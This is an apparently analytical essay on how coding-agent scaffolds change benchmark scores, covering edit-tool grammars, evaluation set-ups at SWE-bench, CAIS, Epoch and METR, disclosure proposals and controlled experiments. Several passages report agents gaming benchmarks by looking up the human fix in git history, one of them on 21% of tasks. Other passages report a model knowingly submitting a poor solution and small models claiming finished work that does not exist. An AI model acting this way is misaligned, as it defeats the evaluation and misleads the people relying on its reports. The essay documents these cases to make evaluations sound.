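The first rule requires an opening line, at least one change and a closing line. Under the second, every line of a change to an existing file starts with a plus sign, a minus sign or a space, continues with any text and ends in a line break (`LF`). A model writing under this grammar can't omit the closing line or the leading character. It can still write a patch that removes `if quantity > 99:` when the file doesn't contain that line, and the patch will fail when the tool looks for it.

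A faulty grammar can make a correct patch impossible to write. In an early version of Codex's grammar, the rule for added lines used `.+`, which requires at least one character, instead of `.*`, which also allows none. The model therefore couldn't add an empty line, even between two functions. A fix in *Agent IDE*, a copy of the Codex repository, changed the `+` to `*`. Because the grammar constrained decoding, the model had to write something else instead, and the tool reported no error. The same mistake would have produced error messages if the tool had checked the patch after the model wrote it.

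### Tools chosen by model family

Training on one particular edit tool is a hypothesis for Anthropic's models, but OpenAI confirms it for its own. In its guide to GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI writes that the model "has been trained to excel at this diff format" and strongly recommends using its exact version of `apply_patch`. It adds that other tools can work but need more tuning and experimentation.

According to OpenAI, a tool that replaces a terminal command works best if its name, arguments and output stay close to those of the command, because the model trained mainly with a terminal. The shell tool performed better when it took the command as one string than as a list of words. If a scaffold has to shorten a long result, OpenAI recommends cutting the middle, since the model is used to this. But a new kind of search should return results that look different from those of ordinary text search,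 or the model may use it in the same way.

OpenCode applies this reasoning to every model it supports. It swaps its string-replacement tools for a version of `apply_patch` when it runs a GPT model, and it chooses among nine base prompts according to the model's name. When a user connects Pi through a Claude subscription, Pi even presents itself as Claude Code and capitalises its tool names the way Claude Code does.

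Barbaste and colleagues describe these practices but didn't measure their effect. The high failure rates of patches from Grok 4 and GLM-4.7 suggest that the choice of format can matter a great deal. Supporting several formats takes extra maintenance, since each one needs its own parser, prompt and tests. If a user changes models mid-session, the new model may also be left with a history full of calls to a tool it doesn't have.

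### A model trained for one scaffold

*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia et al., 2026) tests how a model performs outside the scaffold it was trained in. It compares two versions of SWE-agent-LM, which are Qwen2.5-Coder models further trained on recorded SWE-agent runs, with the original models. The task is to write a missing method in Django, and the test set contains 359 methods.

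Without a scaffold, the prompt contained the whole file and the model answered with the method. In SWE-agent, the model received only the file's path and a description, and had ten steps to open the file, write the method and submit.

| Model | In SWE-agent, 10 steps | No scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.0% | 52.9% |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | 24.5% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 8.6% | 64.1% |
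| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 39.6% | 66.6% |

Training raised the small model's score by 24.5 points inside the scaffold but lowered it by 47 points outside it. Much of that drop came from formatting. In 113 cases where the original model had been right, the trained one produced output that the graders couldn't run, typically because it wrapped the method in tags from its agent training. The large model gained 31 points in the scaffold and could still answer plainly.

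Ten steps were too few to measure skill fairly. With 75 steps, SWE-agent-LM-32B reached 63.5%, close to its score without a scaffold. Shibaev and colleagues didn't give the original models 75 steps, so some of the trained models' advantage may be speed, since a model that knows the tools wastes fewer of its ten steps. They also didn't test a second scaffold with a different editor, which would have been the closest parallel to Claude in Pi.

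Across seven trained models and three kinds of Django task, 47% of the answers that went from right to wrong failed because of their format or indentation. The rest contained real programming mistakes.

These results come from small models with narrow training, and the 32-billion-parameter model did much better than the 7-billion one. Ronacher's case suggests that size alone doesn't remove the problem. This complicates any comparison in a common scaffold, because two models can have the same editor, prompt and step limit when only one was trained with that editor. In the AgentLens logs, Claude Haiku 4.5's edits succeeded far more often in Claude Code than in the scaffold it shared with other models. Training with Claude Code's editor could explain that gap, but so could Claude Code's silent repairs, and the logs don't separate the two.

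## How studies fix a common scaffold

A common scaffold is one scaffold that a study uses unchanged for every model it compares. Any difference in score then comes from the models, or from how well the scaffold suits each of them. To compare scores across two studies, the two scaffolds also have to match, and they can differ in many places:

| What must match | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|
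| Tools and their descriptions | One description advises running long commands in the background; with the other, the same commands time out |
| Prompts | Only one prompt tells the model to leave the tests alone |
| Parser and retries | One scaffold returns a malformed call for correction; the other ends the run |
| Output truncation | One keeps the end of a test log, where the failures are; the other keeps the start |
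| Context handling | When the context window is full, one summarises the history; the other stops |
| Step, cost and time limits | A slow model finishes within one limit but not the other |
| Network access | An agent with access can download the human fix |
| Software versions | An update changes how the scaffold reads commands |
| Number of attempts | One agent can submit again after a wrong answer |

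A short description of an agent's tools leaves out most of these details. *SWE-Agent Cli Guides*, the documentation for a version of SWE-agent that runs in MiniSandbox, gives a sample configuration with a shell, an Anthropic-style editor and a submit command. UK AISI's *ReAct Agent* builds an example agent from a shell, an Anthropic-style editor and a submit tool. Two studies that used these different set-ups could both describe their tools as "bash, an editor and submit".

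The MiniSandbox agent has to stop after 150 steps or 300 seconds. If the web shop's tests took two minutes, the agent could run them at most twice. The UK AISI agent has no such limits unless the evaluator adds them. Its example for security puzzles allows three submissions, and the agent can keep working after a wrong one. If each submission had an independent 40% chance of being right, allowing three instead of one would raise the share of tasks solved from 40% to 78%.

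### SWE-bench and SWE-Bench Pro

As of November 2026, SWE-bench's Verified leaderboard by default shows results for models run in mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold that gives the model only a bash tool and ends the run when a set marker is printed. The maintainers use the same configuration for every model and list the scaffold's version number beside each result.

SWE-bench's maintainers warn that the switch to tool calls may make results from versions 1 and 2 incomparable. The temperature setting, which controls how random a model's output is, also changed. Version 1 set it to zero where the model allowed this, and version 2 does not set it. The maintainers make general fixes and clarify the prompt, but they don't tune the set-up for higher scores. Tuning would tend to favour the models they tuned it on.

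Scale AI, which created SWE-Bench Pro, first ran models on it using SWE-agent, with a limit of 50 turns and a budget of $2 per task. In October 2025, Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* announced new runs with 250 turns and no cost limit, because the old limits had held the models back. As of October 2026, the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* mixes three set-ups: some results come from the 50-turn runs, others from the 250-turn runs, and the top five from mini-SWE-agent.

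Gemini 3.1 Pro, in fifth place with 46.1%, and Claude Opus 4.5, in sixth with 45.9%, therefore ran in different scaffolds. Scale AI found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 got comparable results in both, but a check on one model is weak evidence about the others.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, runs SWE-Bench Pro in a third scaffold, Terminus-2. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* gives each task 100 minutes, 8 processors and 16 GB of memory. Its engineers had found agents looking up the human fix in the repository's git history or on GitHub, so they hid the history and blocked GitHub's addresses. They note that the original SWE-agent set-up left the full history visible. SWE-Bench Pro scores can therefore differ in whether the agent had access to the human fix.

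A common scaffold also can't repair bad tasks. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* withdrew the company's recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro. According to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*, OpenAI considered almost 30% of the benchmark's tests broken.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) standardises the evaluation harness but lets the scaffold vary. A scaffold only has to provide a Python function called `run`, which takes a task and returns an answer (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, 2026). The scaffold's developer chooses the tools, and the run ends when the function returns.

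For bug fixing, HAL uses 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and two scaffolds, SWE-agent and a "generalist" agent that also works on other benchmarks. Readers can compare different models on one scaffold or the same model on both. The newest models on the *SWE-bench Verified Mini* leaderboard date from October 2025. All but two of its 33 rows are each based on a single run, where one task changes the score by two percentage points.

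The HAL team also found that the model can change while the scaffold stays the same. One provider, Together AI, replaced DeepSeek R1 with a new version under the same name without notice. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to several providers, could send successive calls to copies of a model with different numerical precision. Some scaffolds failed silently when a provider rate-limited requests, and the evaluation harness counted those failures as wrong answers. Providers also define "high" reasoning effort differently, so the same setting can mean different things.

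### Inspect and Terminal-Bench

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework, supplies the parts for a common scaffold. In UK AISI's *Standard Tools*, `bash` starts a new shell for each command, `bash_session` keeps one open, and `text_editor` views and changes files. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.agent* reference (November 2026) describes a standard loop that runs until the model calls `submit()`. If the model answers without a tool call, the scaffold prompts it to continue or submit. By default, the agent gets one attempt and the run ends when the context window is full, but an evaluator can have the history shortened or summarised instead.

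Terminal-Bench is a set of tasks that agents carry out in a terminal. Its evaluation harness, Harbor, has separate options for the agent and the model, so users can test any compatible pair. The current Terminal-Bench instructions are for running Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code on version 4.0.0 of the task set, with five attempts per task. The version also matters because, according to Harbor, version 2.1 changed 26 tasks, in some cases by altering their time limits or computing resources.

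Harbor's *Terminus-2* describes Harbor's reference scaffold of the same name, whose only tool is a terminal session that stays open and receives keystrokes from the model. The model can therefore use interactive programs such as `vim` and `less`, which would hang most shell tools. When fewer than 8,000 tokens of the context window remain, the model summarises the history in one call, writes questions about what the summary left out in a second, and answers them from the full history in a third. The default limit is a million turns, so in practice the task's time limit stops an agent that doesn't finish by itself.

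### How Epoch AI and METR choose theirs

Epoch AI, a research organisation, gives models a shell, an Anthropic-style text editor and an OpenAI-style `apply_patch` tool. According to its documentation for SWE-bench Verified, these editors belong to the two leading interfaces for coding models, have public specifications and have changed little over several model generations. Each run may use up to 2 million uncached tokens and 20 million tokens that the provider has cached from earlier calls. If a run exceeds either limit, the scaffold submits the files as they are after that turn. The agent has no network access, and Epoch removes all git history from after the issue.

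Epoch grades 484 of the 500 tasks because the other 16 don't run reliably on its machines. Developers have used other subsets, such as 477 tasks for GPT-5 and 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch estimates that leaving out its 16 tasks would change GPT-5 mini's score on the SWE-bench leaderboard by only 0.1 points.

When Epoch overhauled its scaffold, containers and token limits in February 2026, scores rose significantly. Epoch labelled the new set-up version 2.0.0, retested key models and removed older results from its default graph. Version 2.0.2 added Claude Code and Codex as alternative scaffolds, and version 2.0.3, from March 2026, is the latest in Epoch's log.

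METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, picks a scaffold for each model. It measures time horizons: the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, last updated in May 2026, describes the procedure:

1. Run the new model on a small development set of tasks.
2. Choose a scaffold, such as ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code or Codex, and fix any failures that have nothing to do with the model's ability.
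3. Run the model six times on each task in a separate, larger test set, with token and time limits.
4. Check the runs for cheating and for signs that the token limit was too low.

ReAct is a plain loop of actions and results. Triframe uses several model calls per step. One gives advice, others propose actions, and others rate the proposals. The scaffold then executes the highest-rated action. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared these scaffolds with the developers' own products and found no significant difference for either model it tested. METR also repeated one measurement with a limit of 32 million tokens instead of 8 million, and the result barely changed.

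### A common scaffold or each model's best one

SWE-bench's maintainers want to compare models under the same conditions, while METR wants to know how much a model can do when somebody has made a reasonable effort to help it.

If a developer announces that a new model in a new scaffold scores five points higher, the gain could come from the model, the scaffold or both. Running the old and new models in the same scaffold isolates the effect of the model. This takes little extra work, since adding a model means changing one name in the configuration. Such comparisons were rare in earlier work. When Kapoor and colleagues searched for published results on their nine benchmarks, they found only two with results for four or more of their chosen models in the same scaffold.

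The argument for testing a model in the best scaffold is that people will use it with good tools. This matters most in safety evaluations. Suppose a company has promised extra safeguards once a model can exploit half of a set of software vulnerabilities. Its model exploits 35% in a plain scaffold but would exploit 55% in a better one. If the company tested only in the plain scaffold, it would release the model without the safeguards, and an attacker could supply the missing tools. A test with weak tools can give strong evidence that a model has a dangerous ability, but only poor evidence that it doesn't.

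However, nobody can try every scaffold, so "best" means the best one found, and evaluators may search harder for some models than for others. Picking the highest of several scores also exaggerates a model's ability. If five scaffolds were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of two points, the highest score would be about 2.3 points too high on average. METR's procedure avoids this bias by choosing the scaffold on one set of tasks and measuring the model on another.

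A developer's own product isn't necessarily the best scaffold for its model. In METR's tests, GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, though there was no user to reply. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code reached the last step of its plan, identified its solution as poor, and submitted it anyway. People normally use both products interactively, so they can step in when this happens.

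An evaluator making a safety decision could first test every model with a common scaffold, then look for better tools only for the models that score below the danger threshold.

### Whether a common scaffold is neutral

Terminal-Bench (2025) called Terminus, the predecessor of Terminus-2, a "neutral test bed" designed without any particular model in mind. That rules out deliberate favouritism, but a scaffold can still suit some models better than others because models differ in the tools they trained with, as the cases of Pi and `apply_patch` showed. A step limit also favours models that do more in each step, and a time limit favours faster models.

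The choice of scaffold can change which model scores higher. In CAIS's results with Terminus-2, Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher than GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 was ahead in the scores the two developers reported from their own set-ups. METR's preliminary measurements also suggest that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe.

Evaluators can try to be fair by giving each model familiar tools. Epoch offers both Anthropic's and OpenAI's editors to every model, and has added OpenAI's native shell and patch tools for models newer than GPT-5.1. Inspect automatically replaces its `text_editor` definition with Anthropic's native one when the model is Claude. The scaffold is then not strictly the same for every model, even though the configuration file doesn't change. This may well be fairer than giving every model identical tool definitions, but readers need to know about it.

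A fault in a shared scaffold affects the results of every model tested with it. Kapoor and colleagues tested several models in the official example-based agent for TAU-bench, a customer service benchmark. After spending about $1,000, they found that the agent's prompt contained examples from the test, and they had to discard every result.

### Proposals for disclosure

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that scores on long tasks can't support a comparison of models unless researchers disclose the scaffold. They accept two kinds of study. A locked study runs every model in one specified scaffold. A factorial study runs every model in at least two meaningfully different scaffolds, with the same tasks, limits and grading.

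These invented scores show what the second kind adds:

| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 70% |
| Model B | 64% | 66% |

A study that fixes the scaffold would find model B four points ahead if it used scaffold 1, and model A four points ahead if it used scaffold 2. Researchers can see that the ranking reverses only by testing both models in both scaffolds.

Zhang and colleagues recommend that such studies report the number of reversals and two variances. Changing the scaffold gives a variance of 25 for model A and 1 for model B, an average of 13. Changing the model gives a variance of 4 in each scaffold. Both models average 65%, so the whole variance of 4 comes from how each model fits each scaffold. The ratio of 13 to 4 suggests that the scaffold matters about three times as much as the model, but it doesn't show this interaction, which the paper recommends reporting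 separately.

They also propose a "Harness Card" with seven headings:

- **Execution:** the container, network access, time limits and step limits.
- **Tool:** the list of tools, their schemas and their error messages.
- **Context:** the token limit, and any summarising, retrieval or memory.
- **Scheduling:** the loop, the stopping rule and the retries.
- **Observability:** the logs and trajectories that the study keeps.
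- **Verification:** output checks, self-checks and tests before submission.
- **Governance:** permissions and human approval.

Zhang and colleagues argue that disclosure will still matter as models improve, because companies have redesigned their scaffolds in response to better models and haven't dropped them. They also argue that a standard scaffold wouldn't make a card unnecessary, because its design would still favour some models and companies have commercial reasons to keep their own. The paper agrees that separating the model from the scaffold is artificial when choosing a product, since users always get both, but it argues that a ranking of models is a claim about the models alone.

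The evidence for the paper's broader claim, that scaffolds often matter more than models, is weaker. In its test, the variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models. But the researchers had chosen three models with nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard and built three deliberately different scaffolds, the weakest with no recovery from errors. These choices made a large ratio likely, and the researchers don't present it as universal. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found much smaller differences in pass rates, of 0 to 8 points, but up to a fortyfold difference in tokens per solved task. Disclosure would therefore still be useful for comparing token use even if scaffolds hardly affected scores.

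The card's minimum fields also omit the prompt, the scaffold's version and the number of attempts. A reader could learn what kind of scaffold was used from an entry such as "minimal schema; structured errors", the paper's own example, but couldn't rebuild it. If companies refuse to publish the prompts of commercial products, a version number and complete trajectories would at least let others check what happened. Even with disclosure, a company could try ten scaffolds and describe only the one with the best results, a problem that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

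### A description that allows replication

The following description is from an invented study comparing several models on SWE-bench Verified. It gives the important settings in words and refers to published files for anything that must match exactly.

| Item | Setting |
|---|---|
| Tasks | All 500; task names and container image identifiers in `tasks.csv` |
| Models | Exact model names, providers and run dates in `models.csv`; temperature not set; reasoning effort "high"; at most 32,000 output tokens per call |
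| Scaffold | Inspect's `react()` loop; study code at commit `4c1e9a7`; all package versions in `requirements.lock` |
| Prompts | Full text in `prompts/`, including the message sent when the model makes no tool call; identical for all models |
| Shell | `bash`; new shell for each command, starting in the repository; 180-second limit |
| Editor | `text_editor`; 180-second limit; Claude receives Anthropic's native definition |
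| Tool schemas | Saved in `schemas/` exactly as sent to each model |
| Invalid tool calls | Error message returned to the model; counts as a step; no automatic repair |
| Provider errors | Five retries, then a restart of the whole task; all restarts listed in `restarts.csv` |
| Long output | Above 16,000 characters, the first and last 8,000 kept, with a note of how many were removed |
| Context | Up to 200,000 tokens; full history; no summarising; run stops when full |
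| Limits | 150 model calls or 60 minutes, excluding time spent waiting for the provider; no cost limit |
| Ending | One call to `submit()`, with no feedback from the graders; files also graded if the run stops for any other reason |
| Network | None for the agent's commands; git history after the issue removed |
| Machine | 4 processors and 16 GB of memory per task; Linux on x86-64 |
| Patch | All changes, including new files, compared with the starting commit |
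| Grading | Patch applied to a clean container; evaluation harness version in `requirements.lock` |
| Repetition | Three independent runs per model and task; mean and individual scores reported |
| Tuning | Prompt adjusted with two of the models on 30 tasks from another benchmark, then left unchanged; earlier versions in `prompts/old/` |
| Records | All trajectories, patches and test logs published |

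## How much the scaffold changes measured results

The effect of changing scaffolds is the difference between a model's results on the same tasks in two scaffolds. If a model resolves 70% of the tasks in one and 75% in the other, the effect is five percentage points. Changing scaffolds may also change the cost or running time, even if the resolve rate stays the same.

Before attributing the five-point gain to the scaffold, a researcher has to rule out other differences between the runs. An agent with 250 steps gets more compute than one with 50, so its tools may not explain the gain. The same applies to a second attempt after a failure, higher reasoning effort or internet access. Prompts and rules for retrying failed calls are harder to classify because most scaffolds include their own. A study can count them as part of the scaffold, but then it can't attribute the gain to the editor or the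 shell.

### How large a gap chance can produce

If a model resolves a share *p* of *n* tasks, the standard error of its score is:

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The standard error is about 2 points for a score of 70% on 500 tasks and about 6 points for a score of 75% on 53 tasks. The true rate usually lies within two standard errors of the score, so 75% on 53 tasks is compatible with a true rate from about 63% to 87%.

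For the difference between two independent scores, the standard error is larger by a factor of √2, which gives 2.9 points in the first case and 8.4 in the second. But two scaffolds normally attempt the same tasks, so only the tasks on which their outcomes differ affect the comparison. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, ran GPT-5.5 on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified in mini-SWE-agent and again in Yuj, Lewis's own scaffold. The outcomes differed on 62 tasks, or 12.4%. If the two scaffolds were equally good, each would have an even chance of being the one that solved any of those 62 tasks, and the standard error of the difference would be √62 / 500, or 1.6 points. A five-point gap would then be good evidence of a real effect. With the same rate of disagreement on 53 tasks, the standard error would be almost five points, and the same gap would be very weak evidence.

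The gap between the best and worst of several scaffolds should be interpreted with more caution, because it grows with the number of scaffolds even when they are all equally good. SWE-Edit reports standard deviations of up to 1.6 points between repeated runs of GPT-5. With a standard deviation of 1.6 points, the best and worst scores of five equally good scaffolds would differ by 3.7 points on average.

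### Large gaps in collected scores

Zhang and colleagues collected pairs of published scores to show how much scaffolds matter. In one pair, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. They took both figures from a leaderboard page by Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents, and the two have different origins. According to Morph's *SWE-Bench Pro Leaderboard* (2026), the 45.9% comes from Scale AI's own runs and has a margin of error of 3.6 points. Quesma (2026) lists the 55.4% as self-reported. Two more scores for the same model lie in between:

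| Set-up | Score of Claude Opus 4.5 | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 45.9% | Scale AI |
| Terminus-2 | 51.4% | CAIS |
| Anthropic's own | 51.6% | Anthropic, as quoted by CAIS |
| Claude Code | 55.4% | Self-reported, as listed by Quesma |

On 731 tasks, a gap of 9.5 points is too large to be chance. Claude Code's richer tools can't explain all of it, because Terminus-2 gives the model only a terminal and still closes more than half of the gap. Leaked answers could explain part of it. Morph describes a bug report from March 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.6, running in mini-SWE-agent, looked up the human fix in the repository's git history on 21% of 100 tasks. CAIS hid that history in its runs. If only one set-up in such a comparison leaves the history visible, cheating could account for most of the difference in score.

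CAIS's own comparison is better evidence for a large effect, because one team ran both scaffolds on the same repaired tasks:

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 12.4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 14.7 |

The gains for the two smaller models are much larger than chance would explain. OpenAI trains its models to use Codex's tools, so the gains may depend on familiarity with those tools and might not carry over to another company's models.

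The survey by Guo and colleagues reports a wider range for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, from 33.6% in SWE-agent to 53.6% in a scaffold called PatchPilot. But this range probably mixes two versions of the model. The lowest score is labeled 20240620, which identifies the first version, while the survey's notes give the October 2024 version for the entries that specify one. The other five scores span 4.6 points, from 49.0% to 53.6%, which is not much more than equally good scaffolds would produce by chance.

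The survey's range for Claude Opus has the same problem, since it combines Opus 4 and Opus 4.5. GPT-4o's range is harder to dismiss. The model resolved 23.2% of the tasks in SWE-agent and 38.8% in Agentless, which replaces the open-ended loop with a fixed sequence of finding the faulty code, repairing it and checking the repair. Guo and colleagues warn that the table summarizes public results and is not a controlled experiment.

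They also compared entries on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard. For the 20 models with results in at least three scaffolds, the median gap between a model's best and worst scores was 13.6 points. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% in Claude Code and 76.4% in a scaffold called Meta-Harness. Different teams submitted these entries and could keep adjusting their scaffolds to the benchmark's public tasks, so the gaps may be larger than they would be on new tasks.

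The widest gaps that Zhang and colleagues collected come from Princeton's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* leaderboard. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in the "generalist" scaffold, and o4-mini's two scores differed by nearly 48 points. Gaps this large can't be due to chance, even on 50 tasks. However, SWE-agent is a specialised scaffold, and few developers would fix bugs with the generalist one, which has to work on many kinds of benchmark.

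Sometimes the grading changes along with the scaffold. On Princeton HAL's CORE-Bench Hard leaderboard, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers, Claude Opus 4.5 did far better in a scaffold built on Claude Code than in the original one, but part of the improvement came from correcting grading errors by hand.

### An experiment with a small context window

Lewis changed the scaffold and kept the model, tasks, tools, context window and time limit the same. The main model was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is small enough to run on a developer's machine. Lewis ran 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified in two configurations of Yuj, with a limit of 480 seconds per attempt.

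In the plain configuration, the model saw the full history at every step, and the run ended when the history no longer fitted in the context window. The other configuration changed three things:

- Once the prompt filled half the window, the scaffold shortened old tool results. The four newest stayed complete, and older ones kept only their beginning and end. In one run, a result of 26,684 characters shrank to 512.
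- If the model repeated a failing command or kept rereading files without editing anything, the scaffold told it to try something else.
- The scaffold corrected or blocked a few predictable kinds of bad command.

| Context window, in tokens | Solved, plain | Solved, with all three changes |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 |

In the smallest context window, 34 tasks were solved only with the changes and 5 only without them, a difference that would almost never arise by chance. In the largest window, where the history nearly always fitted, 9 were solved only with the changes and 10 only without them. Results were similar on 316 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, where the number solved with the changes rose from 31 to 72 in a window of 49,152 tokens but fell from 101 to 99 in the largest one.

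Much of the gain came from the agent being able to continue. In the smallest window, the plain agent often had to stop with an unfinished patch. With the changes, the agent took about twice as many turns (6,517 against 3,280) and read 80.7 million prompt tokens instead of 37.8 million. It solved more tasks but used more tokens per solved task (1.12 million against 0.88 million). The changes still help someone whose hardware can't hold a larger window, but a larger window helped more, raising the plain agent's total from 43 solved tasks to 102.

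Lewis then tested the same three changes, unadjusted, on three other models in the smallest window. Devstral went from 22 solved tasks to 53, Qwen3.8 from 32 to 54 and Nemotron from 16 to 25. Each model attempted each task once per configuration, and Nemotron's gain could be due to chance. The experiment didn't test the three changes separately, so it's unclear how much the warnings about repetition contributed, if at all.

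### Small effects in controlled comparisons

For SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on all 642 tasks. Each model had a million-token context window and 50 minutes per task. mini-SWE-agent offered only bash and killed any command after 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode also had tools for reading, searching and editing, and had no such limit.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
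|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

GLM-5.3's three scores differ no more than three runs in the same scaffold might. Kimi K3 did slightly worse in Pi than in OpenCode (*p* = 0.03), but this is weak evidence because the table allows nine such comparisons. Inkling also did worse in Pi than in OpenCode, and that difference is real. It solved 66 tasks in OpenCode that it didn't solve in Pi, and 18 in Pi that it didn't solve in OpenCode.

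A retry rule may have narrowed the gaps between scaffolds. If a run reached the time limit or crashed for outside reasons without passing, the researchers repeated it once and counted the second attempt. They applied the rule to all runs, but a scaffold that ran out of time more often would have had more runs repeated.

Dan and colleagues also split the variance in whether a run solved its task by source. Differences between tasks explained 31.7%, the model 2.65%, the scaffold 0.29%, and the interaction between model and scaffold 0.36%. The remaining 65% was variation between runs of the same task.

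Changing the scaffold affected token use more than accuracy, at least for one model. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, while GLM-5.3 used between 3.5 and 3.7 million in all three scaffolds. Among comparable runs, the odds of success were about twice as high when the agent ran tests after its last edit. This doesn't prove that the tests helped, because an agent with a working fix may be more likely to get as far as running them.

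*SWE-Serve* compared mini-SWE-agent with the developers' own products on its 53 tasks, with three runs of each:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Developer's scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.5% | 73.6% (Codex) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.5% | 69.8% (Claude Code) |

These gaps amount to three attempts out of 159 for Codex and nine for Claude Code. There is no sign that the developers' richer tools raise the score, but 53 tasks are too few to show that mini-SWE-agent is better. The researchers had also picked each model's reasoning effort by its score in mini-SWE-agent, which slightly favours that scaffold. However, only mini-SWE-agent had a limit of 350 steps, which works against it. Codex and Claude Code both finished sooner on average but cost more.

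According to Morph, a test by the research centre imec again found similar accuracy at different costs. The model GLM-5.3-Flash solved 33 of 64 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro in Codex, and 32 each in Claude Code and Pi. Computing costs were $22.80 in Codex and $45.00 in each of the others.

The fortyfold difference in tokens that *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports is much less convincing. With the model Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose recorded the fewest tokens of any scaffold, about 28,000 per solved task. It solved about half of its tasks, so it recorded roughly 13,000 tokens per attempt, or fewer than 800 for each of 18 turns. An agent that resends its instructions and history with every call would normally need many times more. Goose reports only a single total, which probably leaves out most of the resent text. The paper mentions differences in token accounting as one possible cause of the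 gap but still presents the fortyfold figure as a real difference in token use.

### Why the studies disagree

Context limits explain much of the disagreement. Lewis's agents had as little as 20,480 tokens of context, and the advantage disappeared when the full history fit in the context. Dan and colleagues gave their agents about fifty times as much, so how a scaffold shortened the history had little chance to affect results.

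Stronger models also seem to depend less on the scaffold. In CAIS's runs, Codex helped the two small GPT-5.4 models about three times as much as the full one. Inkling, the weakest of Dan and colleagues' three models, was the only one with a large gap. CODESTRUCT's editing tools doubled GPT-5-nano's score but hardly changed GPT-5's. Very small models may need help even with determining when they have finished. *Mingbird* (2026), a scaffold for models of one to nine billion parameters, checks the work itself because such models report tasks as done when the output file doesn't exist. Nemotron was an exception to the pattern, since it solved the fewest tasks in Lewis's plain configuration and also gained the fewest from the changes.

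A scaffold has little room to visibly change the score of a model near the top of a benchmark. Kimi K3 scored 97.7% in OpenCode and 96.0% in Pi, a small drop in score but an increase from 15 failures to 26. Of the 51 tasks that Dan and colleagues classify as hard, Kimi K3 solved 45 in OpenCode and 41 in Pi, while Inkling solved 32 in OpenCode and 21 in Pi. These differences are rough because there are so few tasks, but they suggest that a harder benchmark would have shown a larger effect.

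The choice of models matters just as much when a study compares the scaffold's effect with the model's. Zhang and colleagues calculated a ratio of scaffold variance to model variance of 7.8, but the same calculation gives 0.22 for Dan and colleagues' scores. Leaving out Inkling raises that ratio to 0.81, even though the two remaining models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, hardly responded to the scaffold. The ratio rises because those two models have similar scores, so the variance between models almost vanishes. Zhang and colleagues' three models also had similar scores.

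Their scaffolds also differed much more from one another. GLM-5.1 scored 52.5% on 100 tasks with the weakest scaffold and 65.5% with the strongest, which checked every step and could return to an earlier state. Pi, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent are finished products that people use for real work, and their developers have presumably removed the worst weaknesses. Comparing them can show how much the choice between good scaffolds matters, but it gives little evidence of how much harm a bad one can do.

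A scaffold can also do so much of a task that the choice of model barely affects the score. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) examined a benchmark for collecting trade data in which the scaffold handled retries, pagination, duplicates and submission. Claude and Kimi both scored 97.5, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. When the researchers left those jobs to the model and compared the answers with the true data, eight models scored between 0 and 0.974 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both changes were needed to show the differences between models, because the original grader had checked only the form of an answer, not its content.

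### How a small share of variance can change a ranking

A scaffold share of 0.29% sounds negligible, but it describes single runs, each of which either succeeds or fails. Suppose half of all runs use one scaffold and half another, the overall resolve rate is *p*, and the two scaffolds differ by *d*. The scaffold's share of the variance is then:

*d*² / (4*p*(1 − *p*))

With a resolve rate of 70% and a gap of five points, this is 0.0025 / 0.84, or 0.3%. Five points would move a model past several competitors on most leaderboards.

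The share is so small because the outcome of a single run is very uncertain. A leaderboard removes most of that uncertainty by averaging over 642 tasks, which reduces the 65% of variation that comes from differences between runs to a standard error of about one point. The 31.7% that comes from the tasks doesn't affect the ranking, because all the models attempt the same ones. The ranking therefore depends mainly on the model, the scaffold and the fit between them, with the scaffold and the fit accounting for a fifth of the remaining variation.

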